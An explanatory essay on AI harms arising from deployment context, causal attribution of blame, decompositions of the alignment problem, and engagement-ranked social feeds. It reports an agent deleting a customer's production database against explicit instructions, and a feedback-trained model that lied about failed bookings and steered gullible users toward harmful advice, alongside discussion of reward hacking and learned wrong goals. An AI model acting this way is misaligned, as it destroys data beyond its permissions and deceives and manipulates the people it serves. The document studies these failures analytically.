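# AI failures caused by how systems were deployed, and which ways of dividing the alignment problem would have anticipated them

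## What counts as a failure of context

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them want. Much of the alignment literature concerns harms that begin in training, when a company rewards a system for one thing and the system acquires a slightly different goal, then causes harm by acting on it. But a system can also behave acceptably in one setting and do damage in another because of the instructions, tools, permissions, users or business incentives around it. Investigators then have to decide whether the model or its context failed. Researchers face a related choice when they write a decomposition, a division of the alignment problem into parts that people can work on separately. They may give context its own part or leave it out.

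In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of a customer, SaaStr. An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. SaaStr had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, and no attacker was involved. Published accounts blame the use of a single database for both the agent's development work and the live site. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline reconstruction of the incident, in which current models destroyed records only in the version with the shared database.

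In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. At the start, the model behaved well in nearly all the practical conversations they tried. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged users to take drugs and told customers that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error. The conversations were of the same kind before and after training, and only the network had changed.

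### Five things that people run together

The model is the trained network alone. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define it almost the same way in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, as trained parameters plus architecture, and use "system" for the model together with its other components, such as the interface. They propose this definition after screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, most of which leave the boundary between model and system vague. The deployment context is everything around the model in use: instructions, tools, permissions, users, business incentives and institutions. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, which may be the same company, puts it into a product or service.

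The EU's AI Act uses some of these words differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal use, and a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model as a "downstream provider".

Suppose a travel agency buys access to a model and builds a booking assistant on it. The training objective is the score that the developer trained the model to raise, such as the share of conversations that earn a thumbs-up. That score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants, which is presumably a customer with the right ticket. The objective is misspecified if it rewards something other than what the developer wanted.

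What the model learned is separate from the objective it was trained on, because one objective can produce several habits. In Williams and colleagues' booking conversations, the model learned from the same thumbs-up score to lie about failed bookings, to talk customers out of travelling, and to act as if it had never tried to book.

Another part of the context is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agency places before every conversation. The agency can rewrite it in a minute without changing the network. The agency's goal of selling more tickets may affect the wording of the prompt and the numbers that managers watch, even if that goal appears nowhere in the software. Such a cause is structural, meaning that it lies in incentives or relations among organisations and people rather than in a single faulty part or bad actor. The last part of the context is access, meaning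 the accounts and payment systems that the assistant can reach. An assistant with modest goals and a sensible prompt can still empty an account if somebody has given it the credentials.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort these items differently in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They treat excessive tool access as a contextual factor but the system prompt as a system factor, because the prompt stays the same from one use to the next. If the test is whether fixing the failure requires retraining the network, the prompt belongs with the context. A Chinese court reasoned similarly in the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues describe. It convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material and placed the fault with the application rather than the underlying model, because components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

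### The counterfactual test

To find out what caused a harm, an investigator can rerun the task with the same model in a different context, then with a different model in the original context. If either change removes the harm, the thing changed was a cause of it. Models vary from run to run, so the investigator needs to run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs. The altered version should also be a matched control, which differs from the original only in lacking the suspected cause.

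This idea of cause is ordinary in medicine. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines the cause of a particular case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which the disease would not have occurred when it did, with other conditions held fixed. The paper also warns that people say a switch turned on the light because the switch acts last, although the light also needed power, wiring and a working bulb. In reports of agent incidents, the agent's final command is like the switch, and the shared database, which may have been there for months, is like the wiring.

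In a hypothetical case, a company runs an agent on a coding task, using either a database shared with the live site or a separate one, and measures how often live records disappear.

| | Shared database | Separate database |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% of runs | 0% |
| Newer model | 10% of runs | 0% |

The harm to explain is the 50% rate in the top left. Separating the databases lowers the old model's rate from 50% to 0%, so changing the context removes all of the harm. Keeping the shared database but installing the newer model lowers the rate from 50% to 10%, so changing the model removes 80% of the harm. The two shares, 100% and 80%, add up to 180%.

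The shares can add up to more than 100% because some harmful runs count twice. If neither change ever creates harm of its own, then in 100 runs of the old model with the shared database, 40 of the 50 harmful runs needed both, and either repair would have prevented them. In Rothman and Greenland's example, which uses hypothetical cancer rates, 75% of cases among people who both smoke and drink are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol. *The causal pie model*, a paper that applies Rothman's scheme to biology, gives the example of household lighting, which has "500% causality" because it depends on a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a power source.

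The answer also depends on which cases the investigator compares. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of chicken whose legs turn yellow only if the bird has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds several breeds the same yellow corn calls the trait genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible breed and feeds some birds white corn attributes it to diet. Companies can disagree in the same way. One that tries five models in a single badly arranged workspace will conclude that some models are careless, while one that runs a single model in five workspaces will blame the workspace with the shared database.

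A unique split of blame therefore needs a rule from outside the data. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, offer one. A factor that alone was active in a case bears all of the responsibility for it, and two active factors bear half each. Write $\xi_{11}$ for the harm rate with both the shared database and the old model, $\xi_{10}$ for the shared database alone, $\xi_{01}$ for the old model alone and $\xi_{00}$ for neither. Provided that the comparison is unconfounded and neither factor ever prevents harm, the share of the context is

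$$\frac{\xi_{11}+\xi_{10}-\xi_{01}-\xi_{00}}{2\,\xi_{11}}=\frac{50+10-0-0}{100}=60\%,$$

and the model bears the other 40%. The figures add up neatly because the rule makes them do so. Luo and colleagues also describe the convention in online advertising that credits a sale to the last advertisement a customer clicked. An analogous rule here would charge the 40 joint cases to whatever acted last, the model, and the split would become 20% context and 80% model. The harm rates are the same under both.

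Some change of context can always remove the harm. An agent disconnected from every database, for example, will never delete one. Rothman and Greenland make the parallel point that every disease is 100% environmental and also 100% inherited. Blaming the context is therefore informative only if the changed context still lets the agent do its job and somebody could realistically have chosen it. Similarly, an investigator learns nothing about the old model by comparing it with one that refuses every task. By these criteria, the invented case is a joint failure, though context is more to blame than the model, because the better model still destroys live records in one run out of ten.

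### When users become part of the training

The test assumes that someone can vary the model and the context separately. That assumption fails once a company trains the model on what its users do, because this creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or behaviour that later shape the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the machine-learning version, in which a model's training data depend on decisions people made because of its earlier predictions. *Performative Prediction* (2020) set out the mathematics, with examples such as traffic forecasts that alter traffic and recommendations that shape tastes. Retraining can settle at a point where the model is the best available fit to the behaviour it has brought about. Further retraining then changes nothing, and if the score was a poor proxy for users' interests, they may be no better off.

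Williams and colleagues built such a loop. In each round they collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies have commercial reasons to do the same, because the ratings are free and satisfied users come back. Users are part of the context, but in this loop they also supply the score, so their weaknesses become part of the training objective. In one set of runs, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from cues about their character and gave them harmful advice, while treating nearly everyone else properly. This shows that a loop can end this way, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real loops do.

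When we apply the test, most of the harm disappears if the trained model is frozen and talks only to the less gullible users, or if the gullible users talk to the original model instead. Neither result shows that training on the gullible users' ratings produced the model's behavior. To establish that, an investigator has to change the ratings before training begins and run the whole loop again, which is slow, expensive, and usually impossible for an outsider. Ezell and colleagues face the same difficulty with reward functions, which are part of the system but encode a goal that comes from the task. They recommend putting such a factor in whichever category best points to a repair.

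### Cause, prevention and responsibility

Even a clean causal result doesn't settle who should have acted. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* uses fire as an example. Every fire needs oxygen, fuel and a source of ignition, but two people can be right about fires and still focus on different factors. An investigator at a burnt building looks for the source of ignition, perhaps a short circuit, while a city administrator who wants fewer fires looks at paper stores, portable heaters and sprinklers.

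Economists who study accident law take the administrator's side. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises their approach, liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the least cost, and if several parties can each reduce it, a party spared liability is likely to spend too little on prevention. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites studies in which the least-cost party tends to be the developer, especially when models act more autonomously or developers know more than operators do. In the invented case it is the deployer, because separating two databases is routine work and ends the problem, whereas a new model costs far more and leaves a tenth of the runs harmful. But if a thousand deployers make the same mistake, one change by the developer may cost less than a thousand separate repairs.

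Responsibility is a legal and moral judgement, and it need not follow the causal finding or the cheapest remedy. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), which Luo and colleagues discuss, workplace asbestos exposure had raised the claimant's risk of disease by a factor of only about 1.18, well short of the doubling that courts often require. The UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure, because it had materially increased the risk. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that a 2026 Colorado law requires courts in certain AI discrimination cases to divide fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A court that applies this law to a joint failure will need a rule for the overlap, as Luo and colleagues did.

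*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if culpability is the main criterion, designers and operators could all excuse themselves by pointing to the agent's autonomy. It suggests looking at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its means to repair it afterwards. Either approach needs facts that outsiders seldom have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, which makes harms hard to trace to particular design choices.

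### What it takes to anticipate a failure

Researchers have published many decompositions of the alignment problem since 2016. To say that one of them would have anticipated a later failure is to claim both that it already had a category for the cause before the failure happened and that using it would have prompted a check that caught the fault.

In the invented case, a scheme that divides alignment into "writing the right objective" and "getting the model to learn it" fails on the first count, since a shared database fits under neither heading. A scheme with a heading for safe deployment does have a place for it, which is useful, but a team could agree with that heading and still launch the agent without checking anything. The scheme passes on the second count only if working through it would lead the team to do something like list every live system that the agent's credentials can reach.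 Security engineers have long had the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs and leads directly to such a list. If that rule alone would have led the team to run the check, the decomposition deserves little credit.

Hindsight makes both counts too easy to pass. Luo and colleagues distinguish the forward-looking question of how much a factor raises a risk from the backward-looking question of its share of responsibility for a harm that has already happened. In their lung-cancer example, smoking on its own raises the risk by 0.83 percentage points, but once a smoker who also worked with asbestos has the disease, the equal-split rule assigns smoking about 52% of the responsibility. Similarly, a shared database that was one untidy arrangement among dozens before the deletion looks like the obvious cause afterward.

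A reader who already knows the cause of a failure can find a heading for it in almost any decomposition if the headings are broad enough. The check must therefore follow from the decomposition as published by the date of the event, and a team that did not know the outcome must have had a reason to run it. The check must also pass some products. One that flagged every launch would have flagged the shared database too, but by then the team would have learned to ignore it.

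## How researchers divided the alignment problem, 2016 to 2026

Most ways of dividing the alignment problem were first developed to organise research or policy, unlike the taxonomies that investigators use to classify past incidents. Nine that appeared between 2016 and 2026 differ mainly in what they count as part of the system. An invented example makes the differences easier to see.

A software firm trains a model on past loans to predict whether a borrower will repay a one-year loan in full. Investors use the predictions to price bundles of loans, and the predictions work well for that. A lender then buys the same model and uses it to approve applications, assuming that anyone likely to repay can afford the loan. The model predicts that 950 of the first 1,000 people approved will repay, and 950 do, but 200 of them manage it only by falling behind on their rent. The model is accurate, but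 its label (the recorded outcome it learned to predict) is repayment, which doesn't fit the lender's purpose of judging whether people can afford the loan.

### Problems for engineers, 2016 to 2018

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer had a task in mind but the system that went into use did something harmful and unexpected. They sorted five research problems by where the process went wrong, and illustrated them with a fictional cleaning robot:

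- The designer writes down the wrong objective. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (a negative side effect), or close its eyes because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- The designer knows the right objective but can't afford to check it often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to judge every item (scalable oversight).
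- The objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot may try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues treat the system as a learning machine together with its objective and its surroundings. They list privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy separately as related work, which they support but don't pursue. Some of their examples still involve deployment. In one example of reward hacking, an advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still. The fault lies partly in how the company deploys its predictions. Amodei and colleagues also come close to the rule of least privilege when they suggest that a cleaning robot shouldn't take a bucket of water into a room full of electronics,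 even if it doesn't plan to use the water.

In the loan example, "repaid in full" was a good objective for the investors but a bad one for the lender. Of the headings, scalable oversight fits best, because learning whether a household can afford a loan requires an interview, while repayment is an easily measured proxy. Distributional shift helps less, since the lender's applicants may look just like the borrowers in the training data.

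The list may seem narrow because Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could experiment on straight away. They thought that discussion of extreme scenarios had become speculative and imprecise. Within eighteen months, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had turned several of the problems into small test environments and run two learning algorithms in them. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted.

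Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced the next division, a shorter one by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues. It has three parts. Specification concerns whether the system's stated purpose matches what people want from it. Robustness concerns whether the system stays safe when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance concerns whether people can monitor and control it while it runs. The scope now includes the system in use and the people who operate it, but still excludes business incentives and the question of who chooses the system's purpose.

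A team at the lender could find the fault under specification if it compared the label with the lender's purpose rather than the software firm's. Assurance could mislead the same team, because a dashboard that tracked repayments would show good results for as long as the lender kept it running. Ortega and Maini presented their three parts as areas of technical safety, so they could fairly reply that they never set out to cover what a lender owes its customers. The meaning of "safety" was broadening anyway. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues extended the term to cover monitoring and systemic effects.

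### Three divisions from 2019

Meanwhile, fairness researchers had begun to object to any boundary that included only the model, its inputs and its outputs. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that fairness is a property of whole institutions such as courts and employers, not of a tool alone. Their example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The developer may guarantee that racial disparities stay below a certain level if judges apply the recommended thresholds. If judges follow the score only some of the time, or depart from it more often for some defendants than others, the guarantee may be worthless.

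"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" (2019) named five traps for designers. The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that has to be fair, such as the judge who uses a risk score. The portability trap is moving a tool to a social setting where it misleads or does harm. The formalism trap is treating a contested idea as if a formula could settle it. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. The solutionism trap is forgetting that the best answer may not involve technology.

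The lender has fallen into what Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. They mention loan default as one of the settings between which programmers move the same kind of classifier. They also explain why a test for distributional shift wouldn't have warned the lender. Such methods treat a change of context as a change in the statistics of the features and labels. Here the statistics can stay the same, because the change was in the decision people make with them. The lender should also worry about ripple effects, since loan officers who see a score may stop asking applicants about rent.

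Selbst and colleagues concede that drawing the boundary around every person and thing that interacts with a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction, so they recommend including at least one technical element and one social one. This compromise is sensible, but a team that picked the loan officer as its social element could still miss the landlord. Because the traps come from work on fairness, they are little help with a network that has learned the wrong goal.

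Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) for policymakers, who by then usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. They objected that both terms focus attention on the last step in the causal chain, either the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it. They added a structural perspective, which covers how AI changes people's incentives and environment, and how these in turn shape the way people build and use AI. They illustrate it with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

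Each of the three perspectives suggests a different counterfactual. Misuse might be prevented if a malicious person had different motives or less access, and an accident might be prevented if an engineer were more careful or competent. A cause is structural when replacing any one of these people would leave the risk about the same. This is the counterfactual test applied to people and organisations instead of software. Suppose the lender appoints a new manager. If every rival approves loans within minutes based on a repayment score, the new manager will probably do the same, and the cause is structural. If the rivals all interview their applicants, the old manager made a mistake.

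The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so "accident" and "structural" can't be separate categories. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can answer that they proposed structure as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse. The choice of word also matters for assigning blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that calling a product failure an "accident" still leaves room for blame, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A company writing its own postmortem therefore has a motive to call the failure structural.

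The narrowest boundary of the nine also dates from 2019. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, were concerned with trained networks that themselves search for outputs scoring well on some internal objective. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended, while inner alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and the objective inside the network. They give the example of a maze in which every door happens to be red during training. The two objectives

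$$O_{\text{base}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent reached a door}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad O_{\text{alt}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reached something red}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

then give identical scores. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that learned the second objective will navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the inner problem as entirely internal to the machine-learning system, and the outer problem extends only as far as the programmers' intentions. Neither problem covers deployers, users, permissions or incentives. By these definitions, the loan model has neither problem. The programmers wanted accurate predictions of repayment, trained the model to make them, and got them. A simple predictor probably doesn't search for anything, so strictly speaking the inner problem doesn't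 arise. Counting the lender's intentions instead of the programmers' could reveal an outer gap, but the programmers may never have heard of the lender.

The scheme was meant for a different fault, so it would be unfair to hold this against it. An agent that had learned to seek red things would score perfectly until the doors changed colour, and no study of loan officers or market pressure would reveal what it had learned.

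### Whose values, and where to look for harm

Earlier divisions mostly assume that somebody knows what the system should do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) split the problem into a technical part, how to encode values or principles so that a system reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values or principles to encode. He argued against the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical part first and load whatever values they like later, because the choice of method may limit the choice of values. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system to maximise a reward over time, so it suits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories built on rights, which rule out certain acts however good the overall result would be.

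Gabriel also distinguishes aligning a system with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. The 200 borrowers applied for their loans, so their revealed preference was to have the money, but refusal may have been in their interest. Until the lender decides which of these the tool should serve, nobody can say whether the rent arrears are a failure of the tool or the result of a risk that adults chose to take.

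Gabriel treats the system as an AI and the people who decide on its principles. He gives little attention to permissions, monitoring and commercial pressure, and his comparison of possible goals deals mainly with one person and one machine. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, acknowledged that most technical discussion also assumes one person and one machine, and called for work on alignment with society as well. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) objects that separating the normative from the technical is convenient for narrowing a paper's scope but hides how the two interact. That criticism applies better to people who have borrowed the division than to Gabriel, whose first proposition was that the normative and technical parts interact.

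Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), divided evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what the system produces when tested on its own, the human-interaction layer covers what happens to the people who use it, and the systemic layer covers its effects on institutions, the economy and the wider world. They wrote about systems that generate text and images, but the layers also apply to the lender's loan model. The model does well on capability, and its problems begin to appear only when somebody follows borrowers after approval. If most lenders in a city adopt the model, the problems may also appear in the city's eviction figures.

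A team can use these layers to decide where to measure harm, but they reveal very little about its cause. Rent arrears could come from a bad label, a loan officer's bonus or a rise in rents, and a follow-up survey would show the same arrears in all three cases. A defender of the layers can reply that people don't look for the cause of a harm until someone has measured it.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper again divided risks by cause, into four groups. Misuse is when a user sets out to do harm with the system. Misalignment is when the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend, and a mistake is when it does harm without knowing. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper is about harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. A loan tool's failure is far below that threshold, but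 it would count as a mistake, perhaps with structural causes. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Its reasons are that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should deal with most mistakes, and that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone.

To defend against misalignment, the paper recommends better training and oversight of the model, as well as monitoring and access control around it, which can limit the damage even if the training fails. An access limit that stops a hostile model also stops a careless one, regardless of which risk the team installed it to address.

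The most recent of the nine defines the alignment problem most broadly. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) starts from the economics of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to someone whose aims or information may differ from the principal's. When an AI system is given the task, misalignment can arise along three axes. The objectives axis is how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal wants. The information axis is how well people can observe, understand and verify what the system does. The principals axis is whose interests count, from the companies that build and deploy the system to the people affected by it.

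All three axes apply to the lender. Repayment is a poor proxy for affordability, the lender can't see the unpaid rent, and the model serves investors well but some borrowers badly. LaCroix thinks the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and that institutions have to keep answering it through audits, incident reports, liability rules and public consultation. He places both of Gabriel's parts on the objectives axis and argues that secrecy and conflicts over authority can't be reduced to either part.

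LaCroix's treatment of inner alignment is less convincing. He assigns it to the information axis because people can't see what a network has learned. But the agent that seeks red things would have the wrong goal even if people could see it, so opacity explains only why nobody noticed.

### Precision against coverage

The verdicts on the loan tool can all be true. The training worked, the label no longer matched the purpose once the tool was moved to a new use, and competition may have made that move hard to resist. The decompositions differ more in what they would lead a team to do.

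| Decomposition | Most direct check on the loan tool | Does it reveal the rent arrears? |
|---|---|---|
| Five accident problems (2016) | Interview a sample of borrowers and compare the answers with repayment records | Yes |
| Specification, robustness, assurance (2018) | Compare the label with the lender's written purpose | Only if the purpose mentions affordability |
| Five traps (2019) | List what changed between the investors' use and the lender's | Probably |
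| Accident, misuse, structure (2019) | Find out whether rival lenders do the same | No |
| Outer and inner alignment (2019) | Test borrowers for whom repayment and its usual signs come apart | No |
| Technical and normative parts (2020) | None, but the lender must decide whether arrears count as harm | No |
| Three layers (2023) | Follow borrowers after approval | Yes |
| Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks (2025) | Test the tool in its new use before launch | Only if testers look beyond repayment |
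| Three axes (2026) | Ask borrowers, and give them a way to complain | Probably |

In general, a narrower boundary allows a more precise check but catches fewer causes. The test for inner alignment has a clear procedure and pass mark, and the loan tool passes it. The three axes make the fault easy to name, but the team would have to invent the check and consider a great many other causes with equal care. The interviews in the first row are both precise and effective, but a team would arrange them only if it already suspected that repayment was standing in for something else, and it has little reason to suspect that when the model is accurate.

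Defenders of narrow decompositions can point out that a heading such as "power" or "institutions" doesn't give a team a check it can run before a launch. Defenders of broad decompositions reply that precise checks create false confidence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that a harm often has a long causal chain behind it, which gives policymakers more opportunities to intervene than the last step alone. LaCroix describes his framework as a way to organise and assess existing technical work, not to replace it. He complains that naming a normative part of alignment doesn't help anyone choose between values. His principals axis has the same limitation, because the lender can't use it to decide how much weight the borrowers should have.

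LaCroix also makes the stronger claim that, for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure the degree of misalignment even in principle. He argues that if we had a reliable measure of the gap between a proxy and the true goal, we could use it to build a better proxy. But a measure that takes too much work to use for training can still be practical for an audit. The lender can't interview every past borrower to produce new labels, but it can interview fifty, which would be plenty for an audit because about one borrower in five is behind on rent.

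## Feeds ranked by engagement, 2012 to 2026

The lender in the loan example used accurate predictions for a purpose they didn't suit. Critics say much the same of social media feeds, the personalised lists of posts or videos that people scroll through. Most large platforms order these lists by engagement, meaning moment-to-moment actions such as liking, commenting, sharing or continuing to watch. People may engage with posts that make them angry or that they later wish they had skipped.

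### How the ranking works

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the usual procedure. Software first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a trained model then estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on, mainly from records of how similar users treated similar posts. The company multiplies each probability by a weight that it has chosen and adds up the results:

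$$\text{score}=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of action $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top, after adjustments such as a limit on how often one author can appear.

Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like post A and a 1% chance that they will comment on it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 3%. If likes and comments both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. If the company raises the comment weight to 30, A scores 0.10 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.40 and B scores 0.04 + 30 × 0.03 = 0.94, so B comes first. The order flips once the comment weight passes 3, even though the user and the predictions are the same.

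Such a model is trained to predict people's actions correctly. The weights given to those predictions are outside the trained network, and staff can change them without retraining it, so they belong to the deployment context. Even with perfect predictions, the feed would still put B first if the company gave comments enough weight.

In practice, predictions of engagement are far from perfect. Narayanan reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. He argues that the algorithms are powerful in the aggregate because they are good at finding posts that will appeal to many people or to a particular small group.

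The social network X published its ranking weights in August 2026, including 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report of a bad post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post about the code, explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts. People often miss this, and a claim went around after the release that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.02.

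### How the formulas changed

Until 2012 YouTube recommended videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading or sexualised thumbnails. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube (2012) announced that it would favour videos that kept people watching. It had made this change to suggested videos in March and later extended it to search. YouTube wanted to become more important in people's lives, and took longer viewing as a sign that they were happier. Total watch time rose immediately. But watch time may be the same for someone enjoying an evening of videos and someone who can't stop watching. By 2019 YouTube's executives were also talking about rewarding "responsibility", though the company wouldn't say whether it had abandoned watch time (Fortune, 2019).

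Facebook made a similar change in January 2018, adopting a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, said the aim was to connect people with each other instead of having them consume media alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported another motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

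| Action on a post | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Accounts of the leaked weights differ. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives 5 points for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a comment, depending on its length, while Narayanan gives 30 for a reshare. The difference may depend on whether the reshare included text.

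Facebook chose the weights in a hurry. In December 2017, someone at Facebook asked in an internal note, quoted by CNN, how staff could use rigorous research to set them "in a little over one month". A spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of research had led to the new metric and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

The change partly worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, though people spent less time there. Users found posts from close friends and family more trustworthy and meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Other staff found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

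One of several repairs that staff proposed was to stop boosting posts that the model predicted would attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests on civic and health posts, this change reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those posts in spring 2020. An internal Facebook document proposed extending the change to all posts, because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. In April 2020, according to a colleague's memo, Zuckerberg said he was open to testing a broader change but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

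Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 that year but left the weight of a comment high. Narayanan suspects this helped posts designed to start arguments, but he adds that nobody outside the company can be sure without seeing more of its internal documents.

In March 2023, Twitter, now X, became the first large platform to publish its ranking formula. According to Social Media Today, a reply had a weight of 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. In early 2026, X released the code for a new ranking model without the weights, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. X added the weights in August, and copying a post's link now has 40 times the weight of a like (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). Outsiders can now see which actions X values, but they also need the trained models and the users' data to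 work out which posts a formula promotes, as Narayanan pointed out about the 2023 release.

### Users' habits and publishers' habits

A feed ranked by engagement creates two feedback loops. The first works through the user's behavior. If post B ranks first and the user gets into an argument under it, the argument becomes training data, and the model may raise its estimate of the probability that this user will comment on similar posts. An increase from 3% to 4% would raise the score of the next such post from 0.94 to 1.24. The user would then see more of these posts and have more chances to argue.

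*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on this loop. Combining personalised rankings with a reward for engagement made the audience more polarised and led people to consume more ideologically extreme material. The experiment supports the existence of the loop, but real feeds also include posts from friends, posts about hobbies and other material that could weaken the effect.

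Narayanan thinks the choice of data makes the loop worse. Companies prefer to learn from actions that take no effort, such as lingering on a video, because they have far more data on those than on ratings or survey answers. But people also linger on things they don't approve of. A viewer may swipe past a doctor's advice about flu shots and watch an angry video to the end, then regret it.

In the second loop, the people who write the posts adapt them to the ranking. Within months of YouTube's 2012 change, some creators shortened their videos to increase the share that viewers finished, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube explained that neither tactic would work, because it was measuring the length of a person's whole viewing session.

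At Facebook this loop affected politics. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed the company in autumn 2018 to complain that the new formula rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

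These witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign would like to hold Facebook responsible for it. A 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages is also weak evidence, because the count began after the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, the one we would expect from the weights. A Facebook spokesman replied that some political divisions in the US had been growing for decades before the company existed.

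### What the experiments found

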